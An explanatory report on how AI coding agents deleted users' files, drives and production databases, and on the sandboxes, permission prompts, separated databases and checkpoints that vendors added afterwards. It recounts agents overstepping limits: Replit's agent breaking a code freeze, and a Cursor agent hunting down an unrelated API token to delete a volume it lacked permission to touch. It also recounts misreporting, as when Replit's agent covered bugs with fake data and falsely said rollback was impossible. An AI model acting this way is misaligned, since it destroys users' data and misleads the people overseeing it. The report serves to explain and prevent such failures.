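# How makers of AI coding agents changed their products after agents destroyed users' work

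## How coding agents destroy work, and where a product can prevent it

An AI coding agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files and run commands to finish a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, and the code editor Cursor. The user types a request, such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent reads the code, changes it, runs it and looks at the result, often many times. Because the commands run on a real computer, they can also delete things. Since 2025, users have reported losing project folders, entire drives and live databases to agents they had asked for something small. Over the same period, the makers have added sandboxes, checkpoints, protected folders and automatic reviewers.

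### From the model's request to a running command

A language model on its own produces only text. The harness is the program around the model that carries out its requests on the computer and enforces limits on them. Anthropic calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. People often use "agent" for the model and harness together. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka more strictly defines the agent as the decision-making loop and the harness as the software scaffold around it, though he acknowledges using the words somewhat interchangeably. The distinction between harness and model matters here because a vendor can change a harness in an afternoon and know exactly what the new rule does, which is not true of a model.

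In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026) traces a command through OpenAI's Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools, a note on permissions, and the folder in which the user started the program. That folder is the workspace, where the user expects the agent to work. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and what to do with it. In Bolin's example, the model calls the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, to print a file called README.md. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, appends the output to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model. The loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. A single request can set off hundreds of tool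 calls.

A destructive command is only text until the harness passes it to the shell, so the harness can still inspect or discard it. The shell then rewrites the text before acting on it. For instance, it replaces `~` with the location of the user's home folder and treats an unquoted space as the end of one file name and the start of another. The command that runs may therefore differ from the one a person or filter checked. A staff reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor wiped out my hard disk* describes a bug of this kind on Windows, in which quotation marks get mangled as a command passes from one shell to another, and a command to delete one folder can end up targeting the root of the drive.

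By default, the operating system does little to stop an agent from deleting files outside its workspace. It grants rights to user accounts, and a harness has the rights of the user who starts it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's terminal access as "Any command you could run". Unless something enforces the workspace boundary, a command that starts in a project folder can delete the holiday photos two folders away. OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide for people building their own agents, tells developers to sandbox commands or filter them against strict lists before passing them to the system.

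The usual safeguard was the permission prompt, which requires the user to approve an action before the harness runs it. When Claude Code launched, the agent could read freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network, which Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls the simplest possible defense. Users can turn such prompts off, and Fortune (2026) reports that some coders prefer to, partly because it saves time. In a full-access mode, the agent runs commands with the user's own rights, with no sandbox and no prompts. OpenAI defines full access in Codex this way. Claude Code's version is called bypassPermissions, and Anthropic tells users to turn it on only inside containers or virtual machines, where the agent cannot damage the real computer. Cursor's "YOLO mode" and Antigravity's "Turbo mode" also let the agent run commands without asking, though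 Cursor's still allowed a list of forbidden commands.

### Which losses a user can undo

How bad a deletion is depends almost entirely on whether another copy exists somewhere the command did not reach.

Most programmers keep their code in git, a program that records the history of a project. Each saved version is a commit, and a user who has committed a file can get it back with one command. But git stores this history in a hidden folder inside the project, so deleting the whole project deletes the history too, unless the user has sent a copy to a service such as GitHub. Work done since the last commit is much easier to lose, because it usually exists only in the current files. The command `git reset --hard` returns those files to the last commit and discards every later edit. An agent may run it to clean up a mess. The pseudonymous blogger yurukusa, in *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents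 from destructive git in fourteen days*, counted three independent reports of uncommitted work lost to git commands between April 25 and May 8, 2026. That is one blogger's reading of an issue tracker, which is too little to give a rate, but it shows that git itself can destroy work.

Developers deliberately keep some files in the workspace out of git, such as passwords and access keys, local databases, large data files, and the files generated by building the program. The user can recreate the generated files by building again. Git can't restore the others, or the documents, photos and application settings elsewhere on the machine.

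People who delete files by hand can restore them from the Trash or the Recycle Bin, but shell commands bypass both. On a Mac or Linux machine, `rm` removes files outright. A user who lost a software installation, games and other files noted in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* that `rmdir /s /q` does the same on Windows. Recovery software sometimes works afterwards, depending on the hardware, and otherwise the user needs a backup. According to advice in the forum thread *Cursor Wiped my Entire Computer*, files on a spinning hard disk may be recoverable if the owner stops using it at once, but recovery is almost impossible on a solid-state drive with TRIM, a function that tells the drive which blocks it may clear.

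A copy of the project folder does not include a live database, which usually sits on a server and keeps changing while customers use it. Restoring the database depends on backups that its host keeps, and records added after the last backup may be lost. In the best-known early case of an agent destroying a user's work, Replit's agent deleted the production database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin in July 2025.

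### Four early incidents

Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* dates one incident to June 2025, when a Cursor user in YOLO mode was moving a personal project from one web framework to another. According to the user's account, *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer*, the agent failed to delete some old files and then deleted everything on the computer, including Cursor. Recovery software worked poorly, but the user restored the work within hours from copies on Google Drive and GitHub.

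A month later the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the AI Incident Database's copy of a Winbuzzer article based on Gupta's write-up, reports that the command to create the new folder failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked. Windows treats a move to a nonexistent folder as a renaming, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until one file was left.

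In late November 2025, a user who wanted to restart a server asked Google's Antigravity to clear the cache, and the agent wiped the whole D: drive. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reports that attempts to recover the data failed. The agent was in Turbo mode and showed no prompt before the deletion, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*.

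In early December 2025, a user reported in *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* that Claude Code had wiped the entire machine after being asked to clean up packages in an old repository. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who wrote that most of the Mac was deleted, published the command the next day: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. It lists the user's home folder (`~/`) after three project folders, and `rm -rf` deletes everything in each folder without asking. Codex also deleted users' home directories in July 2026.

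All four accounts come from the people who lost the files, and the evidence varies in strength. The Claude Code report includes the exact command, though it became public through a Claude diagnosis of the user's log. The Antigravity user posted a video. The agent's explanation that it had "incorrectly targeted the root" of the drive is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not it has the facts. The Cursor account has no command to examine. Still, the accounts fit well with how shells behave. In three of the four, the agent did roughly the right thing to the wrong target, and none of the accounts requires a malicious or even an especially confused model to explain it.

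Anthropic defends asking the user on the ground that Claude Code's average user is a developer, who can read shell commands and knows what `rm -rf` does. That may be true of the average user, but it poorly describes the users in the Cursor, Gemini and Antigravity incidents. The Cursor user was a program manager working on personal projects. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, relaying a report by Mashable, notes that Gupta was not a developer. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes the Antigravity user as a photographer from Greece, and that user complained that nothing during setup had suggested backups or a container.

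### Where a product can step in

A maker can begin by limiting what the agent can reach. A sandbox limits its access to files and network hosts, and the operating system refuses any write outside the permitted folders, whatever the command looks like. Giving the agent only a development database, the copy of an app's data used for building and testing, protects customer records in the same way. These limits work even if nobody recognises the mistake in time. Had Claude Code's December command run in a sandbox that allowed writes only in the workspace, the user's documents, desktop and stored passwords would have survived. The command would still have deleted the whole project, not just the three folders meant for deletion, because the workspace was inside the home folder it was emptying. Anything the agent can still write to remains exposed, including uncommitted code. A sandbox can also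 have gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers Codex's own shell tool but not tools that the user connects from outside.

OpenAI separates the rules for when Codex must ask permission from the limits on what it can technically do. In the permission layer, the harness holds a command back and either shows the user a permission prompt or blocks the command under a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden commands or a protected path (a file or folder the agent may not change). Prompts depend on somebody reading them. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of them, although a high approval rate isn't a problem in itself, since most commands are fine. Within weeks of launch, it also saw approval fatigue, where users read each prompt less carefully as prompts become more numerous. Reading the prompts may not be enough either. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents and so has a commercial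 interest in this argument, recounts an October 2025 report by the developer Mike Wolak, whose files Claude Code deleted with the permission system switched on. The system had not detected, before Wolak approved the command, how destructive it would be once expanded.

Fixed rules do not depend on a person staying alert, but they catch only what somebody thought of beforehand. The Cursor user had forbidden one command, `git reset --hard`, because the agent had once run it unasked, but that rule did not cover the deletion that emptied the machine. Gupta's files disappeared through moves and renames, so a ban on delete commands would not have saved them.

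A product can also have a second model review the action in the user's place. Unlike a list, this reviewer can take context into account. Deleting a folder of build files is routine after a request to clean up but alarming after a request to fix a spelling mistake. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a reviewer of this kind in Claude Code, where it is now on by default in ordinary terminal sessions. In OpenAI's Codex, the user is the default reviewer and the second model is optional. Because the second model relies on judgment, it will sometimes be wrong, and no vendor can reduce its miss rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through, to zero.

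The remaining approach is to accept that a bad command will eventually run and make its effects reversible. Backups do this, and so do checkpoints, which are saved states of the files that the user can return to. But checkpoints do not cover every change. Anthropic explains that returning to a checkpoint in Claude Code does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file in the same conversation. Shell commands did the damage in at least three of the four incidents above. A checkpoint on the user's machine also cannot restore a remote database.

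Each of these measures has uses unrelated to accidental deletion, which makes it hard to tell why a vendor introduced it. Anthropic, for example, attributes Claude Code's sandbox to users approving prompts incautiously rather than to the wiped machines, and it also relies on such boundaries to stop attackers from stealing data. Adversa AI says the Antigravity deletion led to Google's Secure Mode, which arrived within about two weeks. That may well be correct, but the timing cannot establish it, because software teams often have a feature under way before the incident that seems to explain it. The vendor's stated reason is better evidence, though not conclusive, because a company may prefer to announce a convenience rather than admit a failure.

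## Separating development data from production data

Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and production, instead of one for both, within days of its agent deleting Jason Lemkin's production database. It said publicly that the deletion was the reason. Replit is a website where people build apps by describing them to an agent. Unlike Cursor or Claude Code, it also runs the finished app and usually its database, so it could change which database the agent's commands reached without asking users to do anything.

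### The deletion of July 2025

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community and events business for companies that sell software by subscription. In July 2025 he spent long days building an app for the community on Replit, without a developer. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) traces the project through his posts. He built a first prototype in a few hours. By July 17 he had spent $607.70 beyond his $25 monthly plan, and wrote that he wasn't even mad. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and then found that Replit had deleted his production database.

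The deleted database had held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the code or the live system, but on Replit a freeze was only a request to the agent. A file in the project contained instructions to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, and SaaStr counts eleven further warnings in capital letters. Such instructions make a model less likely to take an action but don't prevent it, and the agent still had a working connection to the live records.

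heise's *Artificial intelligence* describes screenshots in which the agent told Lemkin that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission, having panicked when the database appeared empty. `npm run` starts a script that the project itself defines, and a script with that name usually changes a database's tables to match the definitions in the app's code. If the definitions leave out a table, the table can disappear with everything in it. That would explain the loss, but the agent's story has a hole in it: if the database already looked empty, something may have emptied it before the command ran. Nobody outside Replit can tell from a model's account of its own panic. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm the part that matters most. Fortune (2025) quotes his statement that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which he said should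 never be possible.

Replit's agent could delete Lemkin's production data because Replit then used the same database for preview, testing and production. Lemkin hadn't known this. According to SaaStr's account, it never occurred to the team that the preview and development databases would be the same.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. He tried a rollback anyway, and on July 19 he reported that it had worked. If he had believed the agent, the data would have stayed lost. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation explained that returning to an earlier checkpoint also reversed database changes. Neon, which hosted Replit's databases at the time, had publicly described its own part in the feature. But the agent had no access to Replit's documentation and answered Lemkin without it.

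heise reports that the deleted records were real but the app was a demonstration, and that Lemkin put his loss at about 100 hours of work. The Stack called "production" a rather grand term for a quickly built pet project, and pointed out that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Both are fair points about this case, but they don't help Replit much, because a company with paying customers would have had the same single database and the same agent connected to it. After the deletion, Lemkin wrote on July 20 that there was no way to enforce a freeze, and the agent broke the new one seconds later.

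### What Masad promised, and what shipped

Over the following days, Masad wrote on X that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". He said it was also working on staging environments, which are copies of a live system for testing changes, and on a planning or chat-only mode that would let users talk to the agent without risking their code. He added that users could already restore a whole project with one click. Replit also promised to compensate Lemkin, according to heise.

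The first change Replit released was the separation of development and production databases. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, dates the beta release to the Monday after the incident. At the time, heise reported that Replit expected the separation to reach all users and apps within a few weeks, with no action on their part. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the early version, in which a new app started with a clean production database, the agent's changes went to the development database, and developers had to move changes into production by hand.

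On August 1, Replit addressed the false answer about rollback by giving the agent access to the company's documentation, and it redesigned the database screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart (Replit, 2025). Replit added Plan mode in its September 5 release. In early December, it switched the default for all new apps to a new database hosted on its own servers instead of Neon's.

Older apps took much longer than a few weeks to migrate. In the forum thread *Development Database?*, an app's owner asked why a database of real users' data was suddenly labelled "Development Database", with no production database beside it. Another user answered that only the interface had changed and that existing apps would be migrated later. For that owner, the new screen was briefly worse than the old one because it labelled live data as something to experiment on. Replit shut down the last of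 the old shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

Replit's *Plan Mode* presents the planning mode as a way to brainstorm with the agent without changing the app's code or data, and Tessl treats it as the fulfilment of Masad's July promise. SaaStr had welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a code freeze. Under Replit's current guide, users no longer need a separate mode. They ask for a plan in ordinary language, with `/plan` as an optional shortcut, and should tell the agent explicitly if they want a plan and no implementation, though Lemkin's freeze was also an explicit instruction. As the guide describes it, the separation of the databases now protects live data, and planning is mostly a convenience.

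Masad's statement links the separation to Lemkin's case about as firmly as a vendor's statement can, but it doesn't rule out earlier plans. Replit started splitting its customers' databases over a weekend, so it had probably done some of the work already, and separating development data from production data was ordinary practice in software long before coding agents. Replit engineer Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* later presented separate databases as standard development practice that prevents accidental corruption. The company said it moved to its own servers in December for reliability and control of its infrastructure.

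### How the two databases work

An app on Replit finds its database through `DATABASE_URL`, an environment variable, which is a named value that the system running a program supplies to it. The variable holds the database's location, a user name and a password. The app's code reads `DATABASE_URL` and connects to whichever database it identifies.

Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that the variable `DATABASE_URL` has the same name everywhere, but its value depends on where the code is running. It points to the development database in the editor, the editor's command line and the agent's sessions, and to the production database in the published app. The app's code therefore doesn't have to change when it goes live, and the model never has to determine which database it is using.

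Replit separates development data from production data by default. It creates a development database with every new app and a production database when the user publishes, provided the development database contains data.

The agent can freely create and change tables in development. It can also read production data through a read replica, a copy that Replit keeps up to date and that accepts no changes. This lets it investigate bugs that appear only with real customers' data, although the newest records may take a moment to show up. The arrangement prevents the agent from deleting customers' records but doesn't keep them private from it. The user can still edit production by hand, by switching on editing in the Database tool or typing commands into its console.

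Some of the agent's changes in development eventually have to reach production. If it adds a "phone number" field to a form, the live database needs somewhere to put the numbers. A database's schema is its structure, meaning its tables, columns and the rules about what they may contain. When the user publishes, Replit compares the development and production schemas and uses a program called drizzle-kit to work out the changes needed to make production match. Thom describes this as a deliberately deterministic choice. The same pair of schemas gives the same changes every time, which Replit couldn't promise if a language model wrote them.

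When a user publishes an app, Replit copies only the database's structure from development to production. Customer records, whether invented or real, stay where they are. The publishing screen flags any change that could remove data and lets the user try the app on a temporary copy of production with the changes already made. This copy serves as the staging environment that Masad promised. Replit applies the changes to the real database after the user approves them.

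### One destructive command, before and after

Suppose a user asks the agent to tidy up a project, and the agent runs a script that deletes the table `executives` and everything in it.

Under the old design, the script read `DATABASE_URL` and connected to the app's only database. When the script deleted the table, the next visitor to the live app got an error or an empty page. The user's best chance of recovering the data was a checkpoint from before the script ran, but the agent might insist that none existed.

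The present design protects data much better than eleven warnings in capital letters did. The script reads the same variable but connects to the development database, so only the development table is lost. Visitors to the published app are unaffected because their requests go to another database, and the user can restore the development table by returning to a checkpoint.

The agent's mistake can still reach customers if the user publishes without noticing it. Because `executives` exists in production but not in development, Replit prepares to drop it from production too. The publishing screen shows a warning, and if the user approves, Replit drops the live table.

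If a script deleted every row in a development table but kept the table itself, publishing would not affect the production data, because the two schemas would still match. The risk comes from structural changes, some of which are hard to judge. When a program compares schemas, renaming a column looks much like removing one column and adding another. Replit asks the user to confirm that the change is a rename, and if the user doesn't, the data in the old column is lost.

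The safeguard then depends on whether the user understands what is on the screen. A professional developer will understand a warning about a dropped column, but Replit also advertises to people who can't code. The Register cites its promotion of an operations manager with no coding skills. Such a user may not know what the column was for, and will probably ask the agent. The preview helps because someone who can't read a schema can still see that the customer list is blank.

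When users publish an app on Replit, they can also choose to copy the current development data into the production database. This is useful when an app first goes live, but Replit warns that it replaces any existing production data.

### Getting the data back

Lemkin's rollback restored live records because they were in the database that checkpoints covered. Returning to a checkpoint now restores the development database and leaves production unchanged, so a user who tries the same rollback to recover live records will restore the wrong data. Replit offers two other methods for recovering production data.

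| Method | Database | On by default | What it restores | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint rollback | Development | Yes | Files, development data and the agent's memory, together | Has no effect on production |
| Point-in-time recovery | Production | Yes, for the last 7 days | The whole database as it stood at a chosen second | Removes everything recorded since that second |
| Scheduled backups | Production | No, and only on the Core plan or higher | The whole database as it stood at the last daily copy | May be a day old or more |

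Since the incident, Replit has also changed what a rollback restores. According to an earlier version of its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* documentation, a rollback did not restore the database unless the user ticked an extra option. The current guide lists the development database among the things a rollback always restores.

Point-in-time recovery keeps a continuous history of the production database. If a bad publish happened at 12:04:30, the user can restore the database to its state at 12:04:29. The restoration covers the whole database, so a user who does this at five o'clock to bring back one table also loses every order that customers placed in the other tables that afternoon. Replit doesn't allow a restoration to a later moment afterwards. The history covers seven days by default, so a user who discovers on the eighth day that a rarely used table is missing can't recover it this way.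 Users can reduce storage charges by shortening the window to six hours or turning the feature off, and Pro, Teams and Enterprise customers can extend it to 28 days.

Replit's scheduled backups help when a problem is discovered late, because the higher plans can keep each daily copy for up to 28 days. However, someone has to have turned the backups on. Replit also skips them while a database is archived, which happens after 24 hours without access. The skipped backups would contain nothing new, because the database doesn't change while it is archived.

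Neither method changes the app's code, so after a destructive publish the user has to restore the production database, roll the code and development database back to a matching checkpoint, and publish again. Without the rollback, the table would still be missing from the development database, and Replit would propose deleting it from production again at the next publish. If the user deletes the whole production database, Replit's support staff can recover it within seven days.

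### Data that Replit's design doesn't reach

The guarantee that the agent cannot modify production applies to the databases that Replit manages, in apps that use the current setup.

Replit's old Neon setup was riskiest when one user copied another's app, which Replit calls remixing or forking. The copy inherited the original's `DATABASE_URL`, so the two apps and their published versions could all write to one database. An agent experimenting in the copy could alter the original's live data, and the original's owner might not know that the copy was active. Replit now gives each copy its own development database. Apps copied before January 9, 2026 from an app with a database could still be affected, and the owners had to move their data before the June shutdown or risk losing it permanently.

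Other apps keep their data with another company. The owner who started the thread *How to get PRODUCTION database?* had built an app for work in July 2025, found that Replit supplied only a development database, and signed up with Neon directly for the live one. This was sensible at the time, but it put the live data outside the protections Replit added later. Users connect to an outside database by saving its address and password in Secrets, the part of an app's settings that holds passwords and keys. According to Replit's help pages, a `DATABASE_URL` saved there overrides the one Replit supplies. The variable that normally connects the agent to test data can then connect it to real customers' data. Whether the agent can delete any of that data depends on the password's permissions, and Replit doesn't set those.

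A user can also give the agent direct access to production by sharing the database's connection string. Replit's Database tool displays the full string, including the password, and Replit warns against pasting it into a chat. The warning is mainly about leaks, but an agent that has the string can connect to production as the app does, instead of using the read replica.

### The Cursor deletion of April 2026

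PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, had separated its staging and production environments. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still deleted the production database while doing a routine job in staging.

The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent ran into a mismatch between credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. It had no permission to do that, so it searched for an API token, a long password that programs use to identify themselves to a service. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.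 The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the command `volumeDelete`, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

That volume held both the database and the backups that Crane could see. The most recent copy elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters where nobody had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

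The evidence here is better than in Lemkin's case. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab published the same command that Crane did and confirmed that the company's system had carried it out. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reprints the agent's written explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits the facts but doesn't prove what caused the deletion.

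A second `DATABASE_URL` for development would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent never connected to the database. It deleted the disk that stored the database, through a separate route, using a key that worked in every environment. Replit can decide which database its agent's sessions reach because it runs both the sessions and the databases, but Cursor runs on the developer's own computer and works with whatever keys are stored there.

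Crane blamed Cursor for a safety rule that existed only as text in the prompt. He blamed Railway more severely for accepting the command without confirmation, storing backups on the disk they were meant to protect, and issuing tokens that were "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab disputes the last charge in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway does offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and project tokens can be limited further to a single environment. Crane's token had access to the entire account. Abdelwahab concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest path granted too much power. Given that, Crane is right about the practical result even if narrower tokens existed. The limits Abdelwahab lists also concern only where a token works, so none of them would produce the token Crane thought he had,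 which could change domains and do nothing else.

Railway turned out to have off-site disaster backups, and on April 27 Crane announced that the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the recovery was apparently complete. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, still lists significant data loss and the deletion of all backups, as it appeared to Crane over the weekend.

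Customers already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to both. It also now delays the deletion of a volume's backups, and Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose what a token can do. He presents all this as a direct response to the incident. He also recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection, which asks the user to choose workspaces and projects and leaves no long-lived token on the computer. His claim that an agent cannot go rogue through this connection is too strong, because an agent can still send a harmful command to a project it is allowed to use.

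The delay would have protected Crane that weekend, because he noticed the deletion within minutes. It is less useful to a small firm that loses data at 5 p.m. on a Friday and doesn't check until Monday morning, 64 hours later. It also doesn't cover an agent that connects directly to the database and drops the tables one by one, since Railway would see only ordinary database traffic.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor, which makes the agent, or Anthropic, which makes the model, by the time the data was restored. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) announced in July that version 8 of Prisma's widely used database management tool would have no reset command, because agents kept wiping production databases. This removes an easy way to empty a database by mistake, but it would not have stopped the request to Railway.

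### The AWS outage and Amazon's reply

Amazon makes a coding agent called Kiro and owns AWS, the cloud service on which its engineers were using Kiro in December 2025. Like Replit, Amazon in principle controlled both the agent and the systems the agent could damage.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report on an outage at AWS. Engineers let Kiro, AWS's coding tool, change a live system on its own, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve its actions. The newspaper also reported at least one other outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

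Amazon responded that the cause was "user error" in configuring access controls, not AI. It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It called the report of a second event entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default before acting, and that the engineer had been using an AWS role (a named set of permissions) that allowed more than expected.

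The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon disputes the scale of the outage, the second event and the word "AI", but its published reply doesn't deny that Kiro carried out the deletion. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* sets Amazon's denial beside the newspaper's account of the deletion. Neither source is neutral, since the newspaper relied on people familiar with the incident and Amazon has a product to sell. Amazon also didn't explain how an agent that asks before acting came to delete a live environment. The engineer may have approved the step or may have turned off the approval prompt, and each would need a different fix.

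Amazon mainly argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the error, but points out that an agent made it. This difference matters because few engineers would consider deleting a whole environment to solve a small problem, so although they often have more access than they need, it usually does no harm. Abdelwahab makes a similar observation about PocketOS, whose agent was never asked to delete anything but treated deletion as a reasonable step towards another goal. The same excess access is more dangerous when an agent has it. So Amazon may be right that the role was misconfigured, but wrong to call the agent's involvement a coincidence.

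Kiro worked with the engineer's access rights, so Amazon's ownership of the cloud didn't help. On Replit, an app's owner can edit production but the agent can't. Amazon responded by announcing mandatory peer review for production access, one of what it called numerous safeguards. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague reviews only the engineer's access, the review won't cover the agent's later decision about what to delete.

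## Checkpoints and rewind

Separate databases protect customers' records, but not the files on a developer's own computer. Several makers let developers restore those files with checkpoints and a rewind command. Most checkpoints cover only files and the conversation, though Replit's also include a database.

Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code in September 2025, alongside version 2.0 of the terminal program. It said they would help users delegate increasingly complex tasks with confidence while keeping control. Agents from Cursor, Google and Replit had all destroyed users' work by then, and those incidents may have played some part, but the announcement doesn't mention lost files. Claude Code didn't wipe the Mac until December, so that incident can't have been the reason.

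Checkpoints don't apply to shell commands or to the user's own edits. This limit appears in the announcement two sentences after the inaccurate promise that users could "always return to a prior code state".

### How Claude Code saves and restores files

Checkpointing is on by default in Claude Code. A new checkpoint starts each time the user sends a prompt, and the harness saves a copy of a file before an editing tool changes it. The editing tools covered are Write, Edit and NotebookEdit, according to Anthropic's guide for people who build their own agents on the same software.

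A checkpoint is therefore much smaller than a copy of the project. If a project has ten thousand files and the agent edits six, Claude Code saves six. That makes it practical to create a checkpoint at every prompt, but Claude Code can't restore a file it never copied.

According to Anthropic's current guide, Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. It saves checkpoints with the conversation, so a user can rewind even after closing the program and resuming the session later. By default, it deletes the snapshots about 30 days after the session's last snapshot, but users can lengthen that period.

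To rewind, the user types `/rewind` or presses Esc twice on an empty input line. A menu lists every prompt from the session. The user picks one, then chooses what to do.

| Menu option | Files that the agent edited | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Restore code and conversation | Return to their state at the chosen prompt | Returns to the chosen prompt |
| Restore code | Return to their state at the chosen prompt | Stays as it is |
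| Restore conversation | Stay as they are | Returns to the chosen prompt |
| Summarize from here | Stay as they are | A summary replaces everything from the chosen prompt on |
| Summarize up to here | Stay as they are | A summary replaces everything before the chosen prompt |

After restoring the conversation, Claude Code puts the original prompt back on the input line, so the user can reword it and try again. The two summary options shorten a long conversation to free space in the model's context window and are unrelated to recovery.

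The user can rewind to a prompt, but not to a point between the edits that follow it. If one prompt leads to forty edits and the thirtieth goes wrong, rewinding also discards the first twenty-nine. Checkpoints are therefore furthest apart in the long, unattended tasks that Anthropic introduced them for.

Subagents, the helper agents that do parts of a job for the main agent, pose a similar problem. At launch, Anthropic called checkpoints especially useful with them. In its current guide, Anthropic warns that a rewind usually doesn't undo a subagent's edits and tells users to revert those with git. A rewind also skips symbolic and hard links, which are extra names for a file that may be stored elsewhere, and Claude Code then warns the user how many files it skipped.

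### One session, rewound

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to move an app to a new settings format. The agent changes `app.js` and `config.js` with its editing tool, then runs `rm old-settings.json` in the shell. Meanwhile, the user fixes a colour in `styles.css` in another window. The app no longer starts, so the user opens the menu, picks that prompt and chooses to restore both code and conversation.

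`app.js` and `config.js` return to their earlier versions. `styles.css` keeps the new colour, which the user wants, because Claude Code never copied that file. `old-settings.json` stays deleted for the same reason. The user can retrieve it from git only if somebody committed it.

The rewind has also removed the agent's record of the deletion from the conversation. If the user sends the prompt again, the model starts work on an app that needs the missing file, with no record of why it is missing. Vaughan (2026) warns of the opposite mismatch in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI*, where a user reverts the files but not the conversation and the agent is confused about the state of the project. In this example, restoring only the code would have been better, because the user could still have asked the agent what it had deleted.

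Small changes to the story give different results:

- If the agent had edited `old-settings.json` with its editing tool earlier in the conversation, Claude Code would have a copy and could restore it, even though a shell command did the damage.
- If the user had fixed the colour in `app.js` instead, restoring that file would have removed the fix too.
- If the agent had done nothing except run `rm`, the menu wouldn't have offered to restore any code.

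### Why shell commands escape tracking

When the model calls an editing tool, it names the file and supplies the new text. The harness makes the edit itself, so it can copy that file first. With a shell command, the harness has only the command's text. `rm old-settings.json` is clear, but `make clean` deletes whatever the project's build instructions specify, and `python3 setup.py` runs a script that could do anything. To protect the files, the harness would have to predict what the command will change or copy every file the command might affect.

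Checkpoints are especially likely to miss deletions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) lists the file tools built into six harnesses. Claude Code's tools can read, write, edit and search files, but not delete, move or rename them, so the agent has to do those things through the shell, where checkpoints don't track changes.

The researchers also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. An earlier version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues attributes 65% of the damage to shell commands and counts 22 reports in which nobody had a record of the changes to inspect or roll back. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss, and in another 31% the damage was easy to fix, for example with a git command.

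These percentages cover only complaints, most of them from GitHub. Users who can restore a lost file by pressing Esc twice have little reason to complain, so the collection probably overstates how often damage falls outside checkpoints. It is still good evidence that this gap matters, and it fits the early incidents.

### What Cursor, Gemini CLI and Codex do instead

Cursor also creates checkpoints automatically. Before the agent makes significant changes, Cursor saves the state of all modified files, storing it on the user's computer separately from git. The user can preview a checkpoint before restoring it. Restoring changes only the files, so the agent's conversation still describes edits that no longer exist. Zhong and colleagues found that Cursor's checkpoints, like Claude Code's, miss changes made through the shell. Agents that run in Cursor's cloud have no restore button, and according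 to a reply in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, this is deliberate.

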